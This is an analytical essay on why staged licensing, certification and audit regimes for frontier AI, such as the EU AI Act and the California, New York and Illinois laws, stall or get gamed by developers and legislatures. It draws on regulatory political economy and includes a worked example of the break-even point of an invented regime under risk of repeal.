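# Why staged licensing and certification regimes for frontier AI stall or get gamed

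## What the regimes require and what counts as failure

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train such models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) long decided for themselves how to test and when to release them. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require these developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, hire an outside auditor every year. The US federal government has asked for some similar measures without requiring them.

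Most of these regimes are staged, meaning that duties and powers take effect on successive dates, sometimes years after the vote. Staging makes sense because a company can't follow a standard that nobody has written, and a new office can't read reports before it has staff. But it also gives everyone affected a long time to try to change the rules before they take effect. Telling a failure during that period from a sensible correction starts with knowing what each regime originally required.

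### Licences, certificates and audits

A licence is permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful. The English Parliament began requiring licences for pubs in 1552 to control "abuses and disorders" (Brookings, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, 2024). A licensed landlord takes on duties about how to run the pub, including responsibility for customers' behaviour. A licence is distinctive because the authority can refuse it before the pub opens and take it away later.

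Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or company meets a written standard. The author of the Brookings essay once chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, and his favourite example is the Tickle Me Elmo doll. The toy giggled when a child touched it and gave off a weak radio signal in the process, so it had to meet FCC criteria. Those criteria concerned the signal and left the design of the doll to its maker. (Where the law forbids selling a product without the certificate, certification does much of a licence's work.)

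An audit checks a company's practices or claims against stated criteria. In a financial audit, for example, an outside accountant goes through a company's books each year and signs an opinion on whether the accounts meet the accounting rules. A clean opinion doesn't mean that the business is a good one, and the accountant doesn't decide whether the company may trade. Similarly, an auditor who checks an AI developer against its own safety plan can truthfully report full compliance with a poor plan.

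A legislature sets the duties, dates and maximum penalties. A regulator fills in the detail, receives the filings and pursues breaches, though in Illinois an emergency-management agency receives the filings and only the Attorney General can sue. Standards bodies turn a general duty such as "manage the risk" into requirements a tester can check. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The auditor compares the developer's conduct with the criteria. The developer builds the model and runs most of the tests. Under the American state laws, it also writes the safety framework, its own plan for measuring dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, and so sets many of the criteria others will use to judge it.

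### The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI

Licensing was the most prominent proposal in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could also revoke licences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar request shortly afterwards, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward a bipartisan framework with licences for advanced models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was more tentative. It proposed standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing or a supervisory authority able to find and punish violations. It argued that voluntary certification would probably not be enough without government backing.

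Gregory Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identified three things a licence could cover: the data centre, the training of the model, and its release to users. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the computing site, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. He argued against regulating release alone, because someone could steal a dangerous model from a badly secured site while it was still in training.

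The main case against licensing came from the former FCC chairman, who had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He argued that a licence shuts out everyone who lacks one. In his experience, licence holders used their protected position to gain political power and weaken the public duties attached to it. He also thought that freely downloadable models would make licensing easy to evade, much as pirate radio stations evade broadcast licensing. His agency once shut down one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The comparison fits models that anyone can copy after release better than it fits the largest models, which nobody trains on such simple equipment. His worry about incumbents is harder to dismiss. He would have kept the standards and the agency but dropped the licence.

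Bills with mandatory audits, pre-release evaluations and powers to suspend dangerous systems were before Congress in late 2026, but none had become law, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Gregory Smith lists loopholes, vague requirements and an agency without the technical skill to run the regime as ways licensing could go wrong. His list applies about as well to the laws that legislatures passed instead of licensing.

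### The regimes in December 2026

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state rows below largely follow the detailed comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU dates and fines are those of the AI Act as amended in July 2026.

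| Regime | Main duty | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce serious risks | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Show conformity with the Act's requirements before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (both postponed) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
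| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing filing |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027 for filing; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
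| US federal pre-release testing | Give the government up to 30 days with a model before release | Ordered June 2026; framework finalised August 2026 | None (voluntary) |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and board review | Signed 29 September 2026; first milestones due 31 December 2026 | None (voluntary) |

In early December 2026, only the EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's law are binding. The EU's high-risk category covers uses of AI rather than frontier models as such. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan.

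None of the seven is a licence of the kind Altman proposed. New York comes closest in form. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers company names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The section requires no information about the model's safety and gives the office no power to refuse a filing. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year under that section, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs and any other penalties that applied. When New York opened its registration portal in November, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

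The EU's high-risk rules are a form of certification, although for many of the listed uses the maker does its own conformity assessment. Illinois has the only binding audit of frontier developers, under SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the step that goes beyond California's and New York's laws. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether it has "substantially complied" with the law, but nobody has to certify that a model is safe enough to release.

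California's law, and New York's apart from the filing clause, are disclosure laws with some enforcement. The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers choose their safeguards, publish them and must then follow them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this design by arguing that companies hold most of the expertise and that governments need evidence about the risks before they can write firmer rules. That is reasonable, provided someone checks that developers follow their safeguards. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI go further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but those developers don't need prior permission either.

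The two federal schemes have no legal force. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). It gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The tests cover hacking ability (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The AI Responsibility Accord, which six companies signed, includes an outside auditor, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring 2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, and the president called it "self-policing".

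### Stalling and gaming

A regime stalls when it fails to take effect as enacted. Anyone can look up most of the signs. The start date may have been pushed back, or companies may still have no standard to follow when it arrives. The responsible office may have no head, no staff or no money. Later, the sign is that the regulator has used none of its powers even though breaches are public knowledge.

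By these signs New York was not stalling in late 2026. It had an office and a working portal before the law's start date, and its Attorney General had announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The federal government was doing worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Commerce Department's centre for assessing AI models had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The same report contrasted this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, share the data with the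 public and set national standards.

A regime stalls when what its law requires does not happen on schedule, so a distant start date alone does not count as stalling. Illinois's legislators wrote 2028 into the audit clause. If audits begin in January 2028, the regime will have kept its schedule, even if that schedule looks slow compared with the pace of AI. A law that takes effect on time may still be weak, but that is a separate problem.

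Gaming is meeting the letter of a requirement without producing the intended reduction in risk. It is harder to spot than stalling because the paperwork is complete. It can happen without bad intent, when a careful compliance department does exactly what the statute requires and no more. The harms in question are rare and very large (the state laws refer to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident), so nobody can tell whether a rule worked just by counting accidents, and outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

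Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a large developer faces a fine if it breaks its own framework. The rule is sensible, but it means the legally safest framework to publish is one too vague to break. Suppose a company's framework promises to withhold any model that crosses a stated score on a weapons test, and the next version promises to "consider appropriate measures". The company would be just as compliant as before, but would have promised much less. The amendment requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so readers can compare the two versions. Developers may also black out trade secrets and security details, and may stop auditors from taking notes or removing papers. There are good reasons for both, but an audit report tells the public very little if most of its findings on safeguards are blacked out.

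### Separating revision from weakening

Loosening a rule can be a reasonable correction. Gregory Smith wrote that the science of evaluating AI was very much in its infancy, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards that could change as quickly as the technology did. A legislature that never revised its first guesses would also be making a mistake. We can usually tell a correction from a retreat by asking whether the change followed new evidence about risk or feasibility, and whether the protection was replaced or only removed.

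SB 315 lets a developer satisfy Illinois law by complying with a designated federal measure instead. Under the amendment's wording, that measure must require incident reports and independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter. Switching to such a measure would change who supervises the developer but preserve the protection. The protection would be lost if Congress displaced the state laws without enacting comparable requirements. The White House accord would not obviously qualify as a substitute, because it is not binding.

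In a harder case, Illinois legislators might propose in late 2027 to delay the audits because too few qualified auditors exist. The shortage could well be real, but the evidence for it would hardly be new, because Latham & Watkins warned in July 2026, days after the signing, that the competence and independence rules would shrink the pool of candidates. It would matter more whether the legislators kept some of the protection during the delay. They could have the state agency carry out an interim review, or accept a narrower audit by a cybersecurity firm until other auditors were ready. If they only moved the date, there would be no audit for as long as the delay lasted.

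The two answers won't always agree. Good evidence may show that a test doesn't work when no better test is available. Dropping the test is then defensible, but the gap remains and ought to have a deadline for filling it. A replacement may also be introduced without new evidence, and then the only option is to compare the new protection with the old one, clause by clause.

Evidence about feasibility deserves the most suspicion, because much of it comes from the companies that would bear the cost, and because governments can create the difficulty themselves. If a legislature gives an office no money to write a standard, the office can truthfully report two years later that there is no standard to follow. Even if the delay is unavoidable by then, it still counts as stalling, because the people citing the obstacle were responsible for removing it.

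## Why support weakens when costs arrive before benefits

A safety law can lose support before it takes effect, even though the legislature has already outvoted its opponents once. Economists and political scientists have several explanations, most of which start from when the costs arrive and who bears them. A developer pays for compliance staff, tests and auditors from the day a rule applies, or earlier. The main benefit is preventing a disaster, perhaps years later, and the people spared will never know it.

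### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs five companies $20 million a year each and is worth $1 a year to each of 300 million people. The benefits are three times the costs, but the rule is still politically vulnerable. Each company would readily spend a few million dollars lobbying against it, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon defending a benefit worth $1 a year to them.

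The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), explained why elections don't correct this. Someone who prefers trains to planes can show it with every ticket, but a voter gets one vote every few years to cover everything the government does. Learning about a single policy also usually takes more effort than the policy is worth to them. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore faces determined opposition from all ten, without gaining any organised support. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which he thought cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He argued that an informed public would have rejected it in a direct vote, but voters almost never get one on a single policy.

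Stigler was mostly explaining rules that industries want. He thought industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. On this theory, OpenAI's and Microsoft's calls for licensing in 2023 look like ordinary self-interest, though it can't prove that they were. Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained state licensing earlier, but he found weak correlations and conceded that the results were "not robust".

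According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the economists were misguided and sent his students into government agencies to test the economic theories. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits were concentrated or dispersed. Stanford's teaching page *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* uses river and harbour works as an example of "client politics", in which a few people gain and everyone pays. This is the kind of policy Stigler's theory covers. The page's example of "entrepreneurial politics", in which a few people pay and everyone gains a little, is closing a tax loophole. Such policies need an entrepreneur, such as a senator with a cause, because the people who gain won't organise themselves.

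Frontier AI safety laws mostly fit the same pattern as the tax loophole. Clean-air rules do too, and Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, sets out the same argument about them: the people who breathe the air are numerous and disorganised, while the costs fall on a small number of companies. Yet the US Clean Air Act has lasted, so the theory is better at predicting where the pressure will come from than who will win.

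The pressure also depends on how much a rule costs developers. Publishing a safety framework costs little for a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A rule that could delay a new model for months while a competitor sells its own would cost far more, so we should expect a much harder fight over it.

### Paying before the election and benefiting after it

Delay is a separate difficulty from how widely a benefit is shared. When a benefit takes years to arrive, the politicians who impose the cost face the voters before they have anything to show for it. Elaine Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform the federal government, observed in *Reinventing Reform* that leaders whose reforms succeed are "often out of power by the time the reforms bear fruit".

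The American pension system nearly lost support because its costs arrived before its benefits. Under the Social Security Act of 1935, workers began paying a payroll tax in 1937, but retirement benefits were not due until 1942 because President Roosevelt wanted to build up a reserve first. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) recounts that a separate scheme for the elderly poor was meanwhile paying out immediately and becoming more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended coverage to surviving dependants. More improvements followed in 1950. Medicare, by contrast, was running within a year of its passage in 1965.

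An AI safety law can't fully copy this, because pensioners can see their cheques but nobody can observe the accidents a rule has prevented. Eric Patashnik made a similar point about public health in an interview with the Niskanen Center, saying that it is much harder to build a broad coalition for regulations that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if their total effect is very large.

### What voters rewarded in US disaster spending

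In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward prevention, using the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and federal spending records for almost every US county. They divided disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the previous three years, controlling for disaster damage, the county's previous vote, its permanent characteristics and national swings.

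Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in the county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all, after discounting future benefits and allowing for depreciation. They warned that these are averages and that additional projects would probably prevent less damage per dollar, since governments tend to fund the most urgent ones first. Even so, the federal government seems to have spent far too little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

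The study is good evidence that voters overlook diffuse benefits, but only weak evidence that they won't wait for delayed ones. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when officials started and finished them within a single presidential term, and they responded no more strongly to spending in the year before the election than to spending over three years. The recipient mattered more than the timing. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so we can't tell from the study whether voters would reward that kind of spending. For an AI law, the findings suggest that delivering a benefit sooner may not help much unless particular people notice that they are getting it.

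Later research gives a more favourable picture of voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, concludes that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports on a study by Bechtel and Mannino, who found that opposition to preparedness came from missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than a lack of personal experience of disasters. These findings are compatible with the county results, since people may tell a researcher they approve of flood defences and still not vote on the issue. But if poor information is the problem, advocates can try to correct it.

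A disaster can supply the missing attention for a while, as thalidomide did for drug regulation. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the drop. The city had been through this before, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government expanded its work on the levees and planned to finish in 1978, but the date moved to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

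AI rules are harder to support than levees in one respect, because they have organised opponents. No industry loses money from levees, and the US spent little on prevention even without such opposition. But AI rules are easier to support in another respect. Taxpayers fund levees, whereas AI rules need little public money, and a politician can support them without cutting anything a voter receives.

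### Reforms undone after enactment

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* follows six American reforms after Congress passed them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes these reforms as made on behalf of the general public without the support of powerful interest groups. They can pass when public attention is high. Afterwards most of the public stops paying attention, while the companies and associations that lost the vote keep their staff, money and reasons to object. Decisions also move to committee rooms, agencies and courts, which few people watch.

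The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and paid for the cuts by abolishing many special exemptions. Its supporters did not change how tax bills were passed, so anyone who wanted an exemption back could ask for it as before. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes. Within a decade, according to Mehrotra and Bayer, rates had risen and many of the exemptions had returned.

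By contrast, the 1978 law that deregulated airlines set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board. When the board closed, airlines that wanted protection from competitors lost the office that had provided it. Patashnik and Zelizer use the two cases to argue that reforms are more likely to last when they remove the institutions their opponents rely on. By that argument, AI safety laws are at a disadvantage, because they create new offices and duties but leave nearly all the existing channels for lobbying in place.

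In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare by a large majority and charged the richest pensioners up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. The claim was easy to believe because the charge was visible and few pensioners had yet received much from the law.

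Outright repeal is rare, though. Patashnik, citing work by Berry, Burden and Howell, told the Niskanen Center that in its first decade a new government programme has a 4–5% chance each year of being changed or ended and a 1% chance of being terminated outright. Programmes that last about ten years become much safer. Opponents can also deny a law funding or pass another that makes it irrelevant, as a federal statute displacing the American state AI laws would do.

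People may also stop seeing the need for a law passed in a crisis once the crisis is over. Patashnik and Zelizer asked whether people would still see a need for the financial rules passed after the 2008 crash if the stock market was booming ten years later. The same question could arise much sooner about a law that won its majority because of the AI incidents of 2026.

### Promises that a government has reason to break

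A rule can fail even if the same politicians stay in office and nobody lobbies them. Suppose a government announces that in three years it will ban the release of any model that hasn't passed a certain safety test. The announcement is meant to make developers build testing laboratories in advance, but three years later some haven't. The government can enforce the ban, which would take popular products away from voters and customers away from companies, or it can grant another year. Enforcing the ban can no longer make developers prepare in time, so the extra year looks like the better choice.

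Developers can foresee this, and a developer that expects an extension saves money by not preparing. The more developers do this, the harder enforcement becomes and the more likely an extension is. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce differs from the best policy to carry out later. In a standard example, a government promises not to build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain. People settle there anyway, and the government then builds the defences because it can't let them drown.

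Changes of government weaken such promises further. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a "commitment problem" in which today's officeholders may change their minds and will eventually be replaced by successors with different aims. A narrow or bitter vote adds to the doubt because it suggests the next majority may reverse the policy. Companies then put off the changes that would make the policy work.

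Early costs can also strengthen support. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that policies last longer when they lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. A developer that has paid for a testing laboratory has a reason to want its competitors to pay for one too, and may start to oppose the extension. Whether this happens with frontier AI depends partly on how specific the investment is to the regime. A laboratory built for one country's test is worth much less if that country drops the test, whereas a compliance officer can easily move to other work.

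### A worked example

A hypothetical regime costs 100 a year for three years while the government and the developers set it up, and 40 a year after that. Its benefits start in year 4 and are worth 90 a year. By the end of year 3 it has lost 300. It then gains 50 a year, so it breaks even at the end of year 9.

Suppose the legislature has a fixed chance of repealing the regime at the start of each year. If that chance is 15%, the probability that the regime lasts nine years is 0.85⁹, or about 23%. With a 5% chance of repeal, it is about 63%. If the designers find a benefit worth 60 a year in years 1 to 3, the regime loses only 120 by the end of year 3 and breaks even during year 6.

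| Version of the invented regime | Breaks even | Chance of lasting to the end of that year, at 15% yearly risk | The same, at 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit until year 4 | End of year 9 | 23% | 63% |
| Benefit of 60 a year in years 1–3 | During year 6 | 38% | 74% |

The risk of repeal can also make a good regime seem not worth adopting in the first place. If that risk is 15% a year, the expected loss over the first three years is about 219, while the expected gains over all years from year 4 onwards total only about 174. A legislator who believed the 15% figure could reasonably vote against a regime whose gains would far exceed its losses if it were never repealed. With the early benefit, the expected loss falls to about 87, and voting for the regime makes sense again.

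The lower of the two rates is close to the rate at which young American programmes change or end. At the 1% annual rate for outright termination, the regime would reach year 9 about 91% of the time. So 15% is pessimistic by the standard of spending programmes, but those have recipients who defend them. AI laws are too few and too new to have a measured rate. Assuming a constant risk is also a simplification, because support should strengthen once people see results. If the risk were 15% a year for three years and 5% a year afterwards, the original version would reach the end of year 9 about 45% of the time.

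The example assumes an early benefit of 60, which is hard to find in practice. The disaster-spending results suggest that the benefit should go to people who will notice it. Incident reports might provide such a benefit if the regulator quickly turned them into security warnings for the hospitals and banks that use the models. Those organisations would then have a reason to defend the reporting duty years before anyone could tell whether it had prevented a catastrophe.

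### The argument that stalled rules were poor rules

This argument assumes that the benefits will eventually exceed the costs. If the hypothetical regime produced benefits of 30 a year instead of 90 from year 4 onward, it would lose 10 a year indefinitely, and the legislature would be right to repeal it. Some AI rules may stall because the people in charge of them have recognized that the costs will keep exceeding the benefits.

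Guha, Lawrence and colleagues make the most detailed case for that view in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and identified two ways a proposal can miss its target. One is mismatch, when the rule doesn't fit the harm it is meant to prevent. The other is conflict between aims. A legislator may want AI to be private, fair and accurate, but more privacy, for example, can make discrimination harder to reduce.

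Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their example of mismatch. In 2010 the creation of a synthetic life form led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would build viruses at home. The fears faded when it became clear that most amateurs were still learning the basics. Guha and colleagues saw the same pattern in early worries about language models. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those students got from chatbots in a widely reported exercise, and suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might work better than controls on models. Their doubts concerned the models of 2023, so we can infer little from them about the danger from much stronger ones, but it is still fair to ask where controls should be placed.

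Guha and colleagues also asked whether anyone could comply with such rules. A government can order developers to watermark AI-generated text, but experts dispute whether anyone can do that reliably. It can also require audits, but the same researchers found no federal agency with the position or resources to conduct them, and private auditors may not be independent. Such rules would stall even if every voter and company supported them.

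Carpenter (2024) reached a related conclusion about regulation modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve medicines before companies can sell them in the US. Under this approach, the government grants a licence based on required experiments. Carpenter found that it fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. The risks may also spread from one system or user to others, and many parties share the work of building and deploying a model. Carpenter didn't rule out approval, and expected better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the difficulties.

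These objections are serious and explain some failures better than politics does, but not all of them, because politics is sometimes the reason a rule is poor. Guha and colleagues deliberately left political feasibility out of their analysis, but they acknowledged that a flawed design may be what policymakers could get through given political constraints. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that legislators also sometimes pass laws mainly to be seen supporting a popular cause, without a strong wish to take on the costs of real change.

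### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

For the first three years, the good and bad versions of the invented regime each cost 100 a year and produce no benefits. An observer who sees a government postpone a costly rule in year 2 therefore can't tell from the accounts whether the government is abandoning a good investment or stopping a bad one.

Comparing duties within one law helps show whether legislators postponed them because of politics or because the rules were a bad fit. Some duties are easy to carry out but unwelcome, such as letting an outsider read internal test results. Others are technically hard but pose little threat to profits, such as watermarking text. If legislators postpone only the easy, unwelcome duties, politics is the better explanation. If they postpone the hard ones regardless of what they would cost companies, the rules were probably a bad fit. The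 EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is consistent with both explanations, because those duties are expensive to meet and difficult to specify.

What happens after a stated obstacle is removed also helps show whether it was the main reason for a delay. For example, officials may delay a rule because there is no agreed test, and a standards body may then publish one. The obstacle was probably real if the new date holds, but it probably wasn't the main reason if the same opponents immediately raise another.

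Much of the evidence against a rule comes from the companies that would pay for it, so an objection is more credible if it was on record before the vote than if it first appears once companies have to pay. By that standard, the doubts about auditing deserve consideration, because Guha and colleagues raised them well before Illinois passed its law.

California and New York are unusually easy to compare because both require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports. If one state enforced these requirements and the other let them lapse, the wording of the rules could hardly explain the difference. We would then have to look at budgets, the two Attorneys General and who had been lobbying them. If both states made a serious effort to enforce the requirements and neither could get useful information from the frameworks, the case that the rules were poor would be much stronger.

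## What is cut from bills and who ends up covered

Opponents of a rule usually find it easier to get a clause deleted from a bill than to get it repealed once it is law, and few people outside the legislature will notice the deletion. They can also leave a duty, such as an audit requirement, in the bill and change the definition of who must perform it. This attracts even less attention, but if the new definition covers nobody, people are left with about as little protection as if the duty had been deleted.

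### California's veto and New York's amendment

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2024. He thought it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). CCIA is a trade association for the computer and communications industry, so this is one side's summary. In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, ending what The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* called a "years-long lobbying battle".

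SB 53 partly answers the complaint about breadth, because its heavier duties apply only to large developers. It also requires no outside audit, and breadth can't explain that, since an audit duty could be limited to a handful of very rich companies. The likelier explanation is that developers have more to fear from an outsider reading their internal records than from publishing a plan they wrote themselves, so an audit requirement is harder to pass into law.

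New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the bill differed markedly from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment followed in January 2026, and she signed it in March. It removed most of the differences from California's law, but New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its higher fines for repeat offenders.

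A governor who can veto a whole bill has a lot of leverage in negotiating changes to it. The legislators had already voted for the text they wanted, and then had to choose between a different text and possibly no law. They also faced federal pressure. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money over their AI laws, and it singled out disclosure rules for scrutiny. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, New York's decision to go ahead suggested either that it was confident such rules would survive in court or that it judged the politics to be worth the risk.

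Aligning two states' laws lets a developer prepare one set of documents for both, and the public loses nothing if the shared version is as strong as the one it replaced. But states that copy each other also copy mistakes. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes these mandates, gives the example of a California rule on labelling AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the rule before it took effect, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. That rule did not concern frontier safety, but the frontier laws could have the same problem. When New York adopted California's framework, it copied the lack of an audit requirement.

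### How an audit duty survived in Illinois

Illinois filled that gap a few months later with SB 315. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the law as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set, with the same scope and definitions as the other two laws and an added audit. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also traces the Illinois law to its two predecessors.

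Borrowing existing definitions probably helped the audit requirement survive. Illinois legislators didn't have to debate again what a frontier model is or which companies are large, so they could focus on one new duty. That duty was also fairly mild, because the first audits aren't due until 2028 and will check developers largely against plans they wrote themselves. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, was listing outside audits among the ideas that both the large developers and safety advocates supported.

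The bill passed too early for the summer's AI accidents to explain it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places its passage before a federal draft that appeared on 4 June, and the Hugging Face breach, the best known of those accidents, became public in July.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

That federal draft was the 269-page Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would take on federal safety duties, and in return Congress would impose a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Displacing state law this way is called preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explained that the duties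 would have expired along with the freeze.

Neither half could easily have passed alone. Trump had demanded a single federal standard since November 2025, but Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need votes from both parties even with the whole federal government working on it. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor such a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the cybersecurity capabilities announced for Mythos, an Anthropic model.

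The software and technology trade groups BSA and ITI supported the draft. Representative Erin Houchin, one of its backers, argued that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed it. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that state legislators had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans among them, so the objection wasn't simply partisan. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for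 productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

Readers of the draft disagreed about what it would displace. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could override all three state frontier laws, and Trahan's office expected those laws to be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the laws would survive.

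The sponsors then broke up the draft, which might otherwise have had to pass through eight committees. Eleven bills that imposed little on anyone, on subjects such as research and education, cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety duties became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the sponsors introduced on 23 July and which was still waiting for a hearing when Saxena wrote in September.

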